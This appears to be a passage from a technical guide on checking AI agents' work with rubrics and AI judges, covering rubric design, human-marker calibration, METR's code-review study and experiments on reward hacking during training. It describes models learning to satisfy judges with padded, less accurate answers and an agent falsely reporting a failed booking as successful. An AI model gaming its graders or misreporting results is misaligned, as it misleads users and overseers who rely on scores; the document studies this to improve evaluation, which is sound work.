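Li and colleagues argue that broad criteria cannot distinguish a good response from an excellent one. If nearly every response meets them, scores bunch near the top and provide little signal for training. *RubricRAG* (2026) offers some support, since rubrics that people wrote for a specific query identified the better response more reliably than coarser ones did. Narrow criteria also help a developer see what went wrong.

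The opposing argument is that many small criteria let a model collect points while getting the main thing wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a model on RubricHub's own medical rubrics with a weighted sum. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Its answers also became four times as long. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

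The experiment also changed how the criteria earned credit without changing their wording. Grouping them recovered a third of the loss, and giving one overall mark for the whole list recovered nearly 40%. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. A large part of the harm therefore came from rewarding each criterion separately, rather than from the criteria being narrow. The full ProRubric method, which also rewrites the groups and adds failure clauses, scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Both scores beat the weighted sum, but the second is still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

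Other studies vary how much of the work a judge examines at once, which is a separate question from how narrow the criteria are. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents detected errors more accurately when they examined single steps or passages instead of the whole record. Scoring each dimension of a rubric separately helped less consistently, and weaker judges struggled with it. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), judges decided whether reference material supported an answer. On one dataset, judging the whole answer was 7–16 points more accurate than splitting it into separate claims. Judging the whole answer was also better on a second dataset, but splitting was at least as good on a third.

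RubricArmor suggests that precision matters more than the number of criteria. On one group of test sets, its repairs raised accuracy from 62% to 74%, while the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. RubricHub's principles recommend 3 to 25 criteria, although its medical and writing rubrics average more than 30.

The danger of rewarding each criterion separately also seems to depend on the task. When two AI judges compared answers without a rubric, both usually preferred the untrained model in medicine, but almost always preferred the model trained with a weighted sum in creative and other writing. A good ending can make up for a story's weak opening, but a long list of sound advice does not make up for a missed emergency. The shop's report is closer to the medical case, because getting the cause of the returns wrong undermines the recommendation. Its rubric can still list cause,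 size and evidence separately, so that the owner can see which one is missing, but an agent in training should be rewarded only when it gets all three right.

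## Testing the verifier against careful human judgement

To find out how often a judge is right, a developer has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of qualified people who have examined the same work carefully, even if the rubric is well written and the formula is sensible. This is slow, but a few hundred careful human verdicts can show how far to trust a judge that will later score 100,000 attempts.

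### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of work that the agent has actually produced. Set part of it aside, and never use that part to adjust the judge.
2. Have at least two qualified people mark each piece separately, without knowing which model produced it, whether it came from before or after training, or what the judge decided.
3. Measure how often the markers agree, and have a senior person settle the disagreements.
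4. Run the verifier on the same pieces. Count its false passes and its *false rejections*, which are good pieces that it fails.
5. Write deliberately bad work that is meant to pass, and see whether it does.
6. After each substantial round of optimisation, draw a new sample and repeat the comparison.

For the shop, the markers might be two analysts who have worked with retail data. Each would get the owner's question, access to the database and an hour per report, and would decide whether the owner would be wise to act on the report. That judgement is closer to the target than any single criterion in the rubric.

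The analysts should record their verdicts before they see the judge's. A second review, with access to the judge's reasoning, can catch faults that people missed, as it did for Rosset and colleagues' reviewers. But a developer who collects only the second verdict can't tell how much of the agreement comes from deference to the judge.

### From error rates to good reports

The *false-pass rate* is the share of bad work that a verifier passes, and the *false-rejection rate* is the share of good work that it fails. Developers usually want to know the share of passed work that is good, which neither rate gives directly.

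Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports on questions like the shop's, and 300 of them are good. The judge passes 95% of the good reports and 10% of the bad ones. Training then teaches the agent to write bad reports that pass half the time, while the number of good reports stays the same.

| | Good reports passed | Bad reports passed | All reports passed | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
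| Before training | 285 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 355 | 80% |
| After training | 285 of 300 | 350 of 700 | 635 | 45% |

The pass rate rises from 35.5% to 63.5%, but the work is no better. A developer who saw only the pass rate would think training had gone very well.

Even before training, one in five of the reports that pass is bad, although the judge passes only one in ten bad reports. This is because bad reports outnumber good ones. If the questions were harder and only 50 of the 1,000 reports were good, the same judge would pass about 48 good reports and 95 bad ones, so only a third of its passes would be good.

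If the error rates are known, a developer can work back from the pass rate to the share of good work:

share of good work = (pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-rejection rate − false-pass rate)

Before training, this gives (0.355 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.30, which is correct. If the developer uses the same error rates after training, the formula gives (0.635 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.63, more than twice the true figure. A judge's false-pass rate applies only to the policy whose work it was measured on, so it can go out of date even if the judge doesn't change.

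Detecting a change this large takes little marking. If the analysts mark 30 randomly chosen passes, they should find about 24 good reports before training and about 13 after it. Chance alone would rarely move the first number by more than four or five. With two analysts each spending an hour per report, the check takes 60 hours of work. Smaller changes need more marking. To estimate a false-pass rate of 10% to within about six percentage points, the analysts would need to mark around 100 bad reports.

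Developers often mark equal numbers of passes and rejections, because a purely random sample may contain few passes. This is sensible, but they must then scale the results to the full number of reports in each group. Suppose the analysts mark 100 of the 355 passes and 100 of the 645 rejections, and find 20 bad reports among the passes and 98 among the rejections. The 20 bad passes represent about 71 reports and the 98 bad rejections about 632, so the false-pass rate is 71/703, or 10%. Without scaling, they would get 20/118, or 17%.

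### How far the markers agree

Raw agreement can make both people and judges look more reliable than they are when most of the work is bad. Suppose two analysts each mark 30% of reports as good and agree on 85% of them. If they had marked reports at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.85 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.64.

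Low agreement may mean the analysts are careless, the question is vague, or the analysts want different things from a report. Talking through a dozen disagreements usually shows the cause. The developer can then rewrite the instructions and start again with fresh reports. If the analysts still disagree because one values caution and the other wants the report to give a clear instruction, the owner has to decide.

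Human errors also distort the judge's measured error rates. In the example before training, if the analysts' final verdicts were wrong on a random 5% of the good reports and 5% of the bad ones, the judge's false-pass rate would appear to be about 12% instead of 10%. Its false-rejection rate would appear to be about 14% instead of 5%, because the reports labelled good would include 35 bad ones, most of which the judge had rightly failed. Before blaming the judge, a developer should therefore have someone re-examine the cases where the judge and the analysts disagree. The review should also include some cases where they agree, since people and judges can miss the same fault.

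Two markers can also agree but both be wrong or too strict. One way to detect excessive strictness is to mix in work that other experts have already accepted.

### Code that passed its tests

METR used this check in a March 2026 study of AI-written code. The study compared the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a public software project accepts. METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 code changes written by AI models.

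The maintainers reviewed changes on GitHub much as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written them. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave the main reason. In each round of reviews, METR showed each maintainer only one attempt at a given problem. It found no sign that seeing a problem repeatedly made them harsher or more lenient.

METR also asked the maintainers to review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. However, they rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of their disagreement with the earlier decisions seems to have concerned finishing touches.

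METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the automatic tests' scores were on average about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores, down from about 35. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in their judgements.

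The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It assumes that maintainers reject acceptable AI-written changes as often as acceptable human ones. The 68% figure also comes from only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points, which METR's error estimates leave out. If the true figure were 55%, the average gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. There is little doubt that the gap exists, since it remains across this range and appeared in all three projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

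Whether all these rejected changes count as false passes depends on the target. Some did not fix the problem or broke other code, so they are false passes by any standard. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Someone who needs a quick repair for a private script might accept those, but the maintainers of a long-lived project would not. METR recorded the reason for each rejection, so a reader can apply either standard. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, for example, the share of acceptable changes barely rose, but many more changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality.

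The choice of verifier makes a large difference to claims about what agents can do. METR estimated the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 50 minutes when the automatic tests judged success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Neither figure is precise, because the tasks in the benchmark cover a narrow range of lengths.

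METR set out several limits:

- Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work.
- The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally run, and some may have recognised the original human changes.
- METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.
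- The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, one agent set-up and models released no later than 2025.

The study also assumes that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where a valid fix had failed. False passes were therefore far more common than false rejections on this benchmark.

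### An earlier review that measured repair time

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, was a smaller, earlier study. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large public projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. It passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes and found none ready for the project to accept.

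Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. One also implemented its main function incorrectly. These faults were about as common among the changes that failed the tests, so passing was little guide to anything except whether the code worked.

This evidence is weaker than the later study's, because the reviewers did not maintain the projects and knew who had written the code. But METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each change acceptable, which is a useful addition to a yes-or-no verdict. The four changes that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers averaged for the whole task. An unacceptable change may still save time. For the shop, the analysts could record how long they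 would need to turn each report into one the owner could use. A report with a missing caveat might take five minutes to repair, while one with the wrong cause might need a complete rewrite.

Code is comparatively easy to check. Every problem in SWE-bench Verified has tests, a human solution that the project accepted, and people who know the project's standards, yet the automatic scores were about 24 points too high. A report on returns has no tests or accepted solution to start from, so a developer has more reason to expect a gap and will find its size harder to estimate.

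### Blind comparison with professional work

OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations, judges work that has no tests by comparing it with what a professional produced from the same request. Experienced professionals base the tasks on their own jobs and supply a finished product for each, such as a legal document or a spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation then see the request and the unlabelled products, and decide whether the AI's product is better than the professional's, about as good, or worse.

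Suppose the AI's product wins 35 of 100 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 55. It then wins 35% of the time and wins or ties 45% of the time. The second figure is how often a client would do no worse with the AI's version, at least in the opinion of an expert who has read both.

The method spares the expert from deciding in the abstract how good is good enough, but it has weaknesses. If the professional and the agent both wrongly blame the new boot supplier for everything, the better-written report wins and the shared error goes unnoticed. Experts may also recognise an AI model's style, so removing the labels does not make the comparison completely blind. Comparing finished products also leaves out the conversation in which a real client would have explained what they meant.

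A developer can test an AI judge by giving it the same pairs the experts compared and counting how often it makes the same choice. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agree with one another. If two experts choose the same product 70% of the time, a judge that matches an expert 65% of the time is doing nearly as well as a second expert would, but the same judge is poor if the experts agree 95% of the time. The judge and the experts must also have the same options, because a judge that can't declare a tie will disagree with every expert who does.

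### Small samples and wrong labels

A judge can look accurate because its developer kept adjusting it until it agreed with the sample. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated the quality of code from 1 to 5. Its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 80% of the time on the 15 directories of code used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 directories with the same instructions.

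If the 15 were part of the 54, the judge matched 12 of the 15 and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the difference could be luck, since 80% on 15 cases has a margin of error of about 20 points. Senior engineers had rated only the 15 directories, and the reference ratings for the other 39 came from a second AI model that Wahi had tuned until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. The lower figure therefore mostly measures agreement with another model, as Wahi acknowledges. The fall still shows why a developer should set aside some human-marked work before tuning begins.

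Wahi rewrote the judge's rubric over four rounds, tightening definitions, capping the scores for known defects and telling the judge to verify its reasoning, but agreement never rose above the original 46.3%. The one change that helped was making the judge write its explanation before its score, which raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, or from 23 directories to 28. This change is easy to make and worth trying, but a gain of five directories is too small to establish it as a rule.

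The individual errors were more informative than the average. One program kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash it under a heavy load. A human expert gave it 1 for robustness, but the judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional style. A second program contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 as well and described its error handling as defensive. In both cases the judge scored the program too high despite a fault that causes damage only when the program runs. An agent in training can exploit a consistent error like this far more easily than a random one.

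Average error can even fall when the judge stops working. In an early version of Wahi's system, an automatic optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's answers, so it recorded a 3 for everything. Because human ratings clustered nearer to 3 than the judge's had, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken judge as the best. A simple safeguard is to compare any judge with a rule that gives every piece the same mark.

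The human labels can be wrong too. In Wahi's tests on contracts, the software that turned reviewers' comments into labels recorded a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even when the reviewer had described a violation. The judge then penalised an agent for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, and an optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

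### When success is rare

On difficult tasks most attempts fail, so a judge can be right most of the time without being useful. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) is a study of judges that must decide from the trajectory alone whether an agent succeeded. The researchers tested them on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines. Software can check the final state of its database, so the true result was known in every case.

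Their system, RubricForge, learns the wording of a rubric from examples. A judge first marks a set of trajectories with a generic rubric. A model then reads the cases the judge got wrong, together with the true results, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. RubricForge keeps a new version only if it agrees with the true results on separate validation cases at least as well as the best version so far. The final rubric's criteria include whether the agent used its tools without errors and whether it fulfilled the request.

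The test set had 62 trajectories, of which 10 were successes.

| Judge | Successes passed (of 10) | Failures passed (of 52) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricForge | 2 | 6 | 77.4% |
| Generic rubric | 2 | 9 | 72.6% |
| Generic rubric with four marked examples | 3 | 17 | 61.3% |
| Fail everything | 0 | 0 | 83.9% |

κ is more informative here than the share of correct verdicts, because a useless rule that marks every attempt as a failure has the highest share of correct verdicts but a κ of zero. RubricForge's κ is only 0.09. Six of its eight passes were false, compared with nine in eleven for the generic rubric.

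Quinn and colleagues emphasise that false passes fell from nine to six. They describe this as "roughly half as often", but it is a third fewer. The two judges disagreed on three trajectories, and RubricForge was right on all three. If the judges were equally good, one of them would be right in all three disagreements about a quarter of the time, so the result could easily be luck. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the difference was one false pass, 22 against 23 out of 47 failures.

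The three trajectories do show the kind of error a developer should look for. In one, the booking tool returned a message that the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The generic judge accepted the agent's claim. RubricForge's rubric directed the judge to the evidence in the trajectory, and the judge failed the attempt.

Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter most, because a false pass puts a broken agent into use while a false rejection only requires another attempt. That argument is good when the judge decides what to release, but weaker when the judge supplies the training reward, because if it rejects eight of ten real successes, the agent learns to avoid most of what works. Both judges also used the same small model as the agent, with 7 billion parameters, so stronger judges may well do better.

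### Attacking the judge with bad work

A random sample shows how a judge handles the work an agent produces now, but optimisation will push the agent towards work it rarely produces now. A developer can get some idea of what might pass later by writing bad work on purpose. For the shop, an analyst could take a good report and change the main cause it gives while keeping the confident tone, or invent a survey of customers who returned boots. The reports that pass show which faults the judge will reward if the agent ever produces them, but the share that pass doesn't estimate the false-pass rate, because the reports aren't a random sample.

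In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of attack for AI-written rubrics. They built 169 tasks that nobody can honestly complete as asked, because the evidence is insufficient or contradictory, or the question has a false premise. An honest answer has to explain the obstacle. Each task has a certificate listing what an honest answer must say and which claims the evidence doesn't support.

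A model first writes a rubric from the question and the evidence, without seeing the certificate. An attacking model then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score highly. A judge marks this answer and an honest one against the rubric, and an oracle model checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. Qin and colleagues count the rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

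One task asks for a single definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection, so it gives no basis for any number. One generated rubric still gave full marks on prevention for the answer 0.0%, treating the lack of trials as a probability of zero. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the evidence could not supply a probability, scored 36.

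Attackers exploited rubrics written by 11 models on between 8% and 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote them. On a harder set of 45 tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates ran from 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed the certificates were never exploited on those 45, so someone who knows the limits of the evidence can mark these tasks properly. Telling three of the stronger models to make their rubrics reward faithful use of evidence lowered the rates on the hard set, but only to between 22% and 49%.

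A rubric could score well on this test by rewarding every refusal to answer. Qin and colleagues therefore added 48 tasks that do have an answer, 36 of which look like the impossible ones. Any set of attacks on a judge also needs some good work that the judge should pass, or a developer may choose a judge that fails everything.

The measured exploitation rate depends heavily on the oracle, the model that checks answers against the certificates. Qin and colleagues took one model's 45 rubrics and changed only the oracle, keeping the attacks and the judge's scores the same. The rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two also flagged all 15 answers that Opus flagged, but this doesn't show which oracle was right about the rest, since all three relied on the same certificates. An audit found that some of the honest answers used for comparison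 left out things their certificates required. In a separate check, people agreed with the original oracle on 38 of 40 cases, which is encouraging, but 40 cases are too few to explain a difference this large.

Anyone who uses a stronger model as a reference judge to test a training judge therefore also needs to check the stronger model's verdicts against people's, especially where two strong models disagree. The tasks are an extreme case, since most requests can be at least partly fulfilled, but many ordinary requests contain an impossible part. For example, the shop's owner might ask exactly how many of the extra boot returns are the supplier's fault, which can't be determined from the database.

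### Is open-ended work improving more slowly?

How well developers can test their verifiers also affects a wider dispute about AI progress. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities AI models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Ten days earlier, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite their own test of agents on open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the leading agents' papers.

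Open-ended work can improve even as the gap grows. Suppose success on checkable tasks rises from 40% to 80% while success on open-ended tasks rises from 10% to 25%. The gap grows from 30 percentage points to 55, but the ratio of the two success rates falls from 4 to 3.2, so someone who measured the gap as a ratio would conclude that it was closing.

The rejected papers show that agents fall short of what expert reviewers require, but it would take at least two measurements to tell whether the shortfall is growing. A pass mark can also hide progress. If the quality of agents' papers rose from 2 to 5 out of 10 and reviewers required a 6, the reviewers would reject every paper both times. METR's finding that its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful has the same problem. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and said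 that much more work is needed.

METR's March study is a better kind of evidence on whether the gap is widening, because it applied both standards to the same tasks. Scores from the automatic tests rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than scores from the maintainers. That fits a growing gap, but METR regards it as weak evidence. Among models that led the field when released, the difference was only about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, and in scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. The evidence that the gap is large is much stronger than the evidence that it is widening.

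To settle the matter, researchers would have to give the same open-ended tasks to successive models and have experts mark all the results blind. They would also need to mix in the same human work each time, because reviewers' standards may change as they see more AI work. They would learn more from a graded mark, such as the time needed to repair the work, than from the number of pieces reviewers accept.

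## How agents learn to satisfy the judge instead of the task

An agent can exploit a judge by producing work with features that the judge rewards but the user doesn't need, without tampering with the scoring software or breaking any rule. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive, because training finds such features by trial and error.

In one widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

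Suppose the shop's agent writes 16 equally useful reports on the rise in returns. The judge gives twelve of them 0.70 and the other four 0.71, because those four include the remark that "other factors may have contributed". Subtracting the average (0.7025) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.0043) gives the four reports +1.7 and the rest −0.6. These values would be exactly the same if the remark had earned an extra 0.10 instead of 0.01. Real attempts differ in other ways too, which dilutes the effect, but a very small amount of undeserved credit can still steer training.

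### Measuring exploitation during training

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this process while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, and a single verifier supplied the reward. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as reference judges and marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores and the verifier's comes from the judges, not the rubric.

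In each domain, the team did one training run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the verifier credited now but not at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three reference judges reject. If the shop's agent newly earned credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and all three judges rejected the one worth 3, the rate would be 3/10, or 30%. If only two judges rejected it, the rate would be zero.

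| Verifier | Domain | Agreement with the reference judges before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The reference judges' score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The model therefore improved at first, much as in Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence with a newer model. Its score from the training judge climbed to 72%, while its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell.

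The exploitation rate can also rise without the model gaining undeserved credit any faster. If each interval brings 39 wrong credits and 61 right ones, the rate is 39%. If the easy improvements then run out and the right credits fall to 21, the same 39 wrong credits raise the rate to 65%. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the number of wrong credits also rose, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Developers who use this measure should still check the number of wrong credits as well as the rate.

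The steady rates under the strong verifier are harder to interpret. The team also compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain. The strong verifier's macro F1 was 0.80, and the reference judges' scores were between 0.79 and 0.81. So when these judges disagree with the strong verifier, it is not obvious which is right, although agreement among three judges is some evidence for their verdict. The divergence under the weak verifier is much better evidence, because a constant difference in strictness would not make one score fall while the other rises.

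The weak verifier's macro F1 was 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, four to six points below the strong verifier's. This small gap on ordinary answers became large once a model had trained on the verdicts. The experts had marked answers from GPT-4 models, which nobody had trained against these verifiers, so the comparison couldn't have shown how well each verifier would judge answers from a model trained against it.

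HealthBench provides a partly independent check, since physicians wrote its rubrics and another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of the gain. The paper reports the loss as a quarter, but the scores it lists give a fifth. With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. On this benchmark, even training with the weak verifier, which the model exploited, left the model better than it started.

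Mahmoud and colleagues did each run only once, so small differences between runs could be due to chance. The overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance, because it also appeared when they repeated the weak-verifier medical run with models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger models gave better answers but were no less prone to earning undeserved credit.

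### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The team had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence why the verifiers gave wrong credit in each case, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds of error. Errors on compound criteria, discussed earlier, were the most common. The examples below illustrate all three kinds using the shop.

| Error | Share of wrong credits | What the criterion requires | What the report contains |
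|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36% | The number of boots returned in each of the two quarters | Only the later number, 440 |
| Implied content taken as stated | 35% | An explanation of why the new supplier is to blame | Advice to go back to the old supplier, with no explanation |
| Loose topical matching | 29% | A statement that the return rate on other goods rose from 7.5% to 9.5% | A paragraph on how returns policies can affect shoppers |

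In each case, the report contains something close to what the criterion requires, and the judge infers the rest. A person skimming the report might do the same. The judges' instructions already told them to give credit only if every part of a criterion was met, so repeating that instruction is unlikely to solve the problem. Marking each criterion in a separate call doesn't seem to help much either, since it changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

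The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. The model apparently learned to produce more of the near misses that the verifier had credited from the start, rather than discovering an unusual trick. A developer can therefore look for these errors in the untrained model's work, before training amplifies them.

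### Hacking the rubric itself

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse work if the rubric leaves something out. *RubricArmor* gives an example in which a rubric checked only the name of a capital, so an answer that got the capital right but another fact wrong received full marks.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this on 500 medical prompts, using the model trained with the strong verifier. The three reference judges compared its answers with the original model's. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

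| Quality, judged without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, much as code grew when static judges rewarded web pages.

However, the judges without the rubric had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. They also scored factual correctness by the number of false claims, from 7 for none to 1 for five or more, so an answer almost three times as long would tend to score lower even if the same share of its claims was wrong. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but judges with other instructions might have scored the trained model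 higher.

The choice of judge also affects the result. In a similar experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared science answers without a rubric. One picked the untrained model's answer in about 1% of pairs and the other in about 90%. The medical finding is better supported because both judges preferred the untrained model's answers in that experiment.

A stronger verifier reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong verifier, the most favourable of the four, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

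These results also make the HealthBench gains less reassuring. Training with the strong verifier raised the model's HealthBench score from about 21% to 31%, but on the same prompts, its overall rating from judges without the rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, so its scores can improve for the same reason as the training reward.

### Why the answers grew longer and less accurate

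The team sorted about 13,000 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those about errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. For a rubric's author, listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer might mislead.

During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Success on criteria for safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can advise seeing a doctor in almost any medical answer. Success on criteria that required specific facts, which a model must know to state correctly, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

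To see how this related to accuracy, the team compared answers to the same prompt from different points in training. Answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was no higher (−0.01). This suggests the extra errors came mostly from making more claims. But all of these measures changed during training, so the correlations can't show that the rubric's imbalance caused the decline.

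Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, provide better evidence of cause, because they changed the reward and kept the model and training data the same. They regard an ordinary rubric score as *recall*, the share of the required content that an answer includes. They added *precision*, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. Their reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. With equal weights, it is

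2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A padded report with a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.40 scores 0.53. If the agent cuts the report until recall is 0.75 and precision is 0.80, the score rises to 0.77. Under the ordinary reward, the padded report would have scored higher, 0.80 to 0.75.

Adding precision to the ordinary reward raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 10.6% to 68.0% on held-out medical questions and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench prompts. Rubric coverage stayed about the same, and the answers were much shorter. The size of the change makes it likely that the ordinary reward's failure to account for wrong and unnecessary content caused much of the harm. The win rates may overstate the improvement, though, because Ryu and colleagues used the same judging instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, and those instructions stress the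 qualities that the new reward encourages.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes much of the harm to rewarding each criterion separately. A reminder to drink fluids can receive as much reward as a correct decision about emergency care and is far easier to produce, so training favours it. In one answer from a model trained this way, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. The experiment used three training seeds, which partly addresses the concern that Mahmoud and colleagues' result was a fluke of one run.

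The two explanations are compatible. Adding up points lets easy content make up for a missed decision, and without penalties, including that content can't lower the score. When the researchers added a needless high-risk test to existing answers, the score didn't fall at all. The experiments don't show which fault matters more, partly because they measured quality differently.

### A warning signal from the model itself

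Marking every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge, the *self-internalisation gap*. A developer calculates it in four steps:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have the model write answers to a fixed set of prompts. The team used 300 prompts and ten answers to each.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model gives these answers when it can see the rubric.
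3. Calculate the same average for the same answers when the model sees only the prompt.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

If the averages are −0.50 with the rubric and −0.80 without it, the gap is −0.30. As the gap approaches zero, the model becomes more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The negative of this gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the model's answers with and without the rubric.

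The comparison is useful because even the untrained model answered well when it could see the rubric. The reference judges gave its medical answers 0.75 in that case, compared with 0.25 when it couldn't see the rubric. The verifier's mistakes also don't affect the calculation directly.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap tracked the reference judges' score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing midway through training, near the point where the reference score peaked. The training reward did not signal this peak. In the weak-verifier medical runs with three sizes of model, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the reference score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training reward was highest. The gain in quality is small, but stopping early also saves a lot of computing.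 The 7-billion-parameter model could have stopped at step 250 instead of 475.

However, a developer cannot use the gap to find a fault in the rubric. The gap kept closing until the end of training with the strong verifier, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The model was learning to follow an incomplete rubric. A developer still needs people, or a judge that works without the rubric, to detect that.

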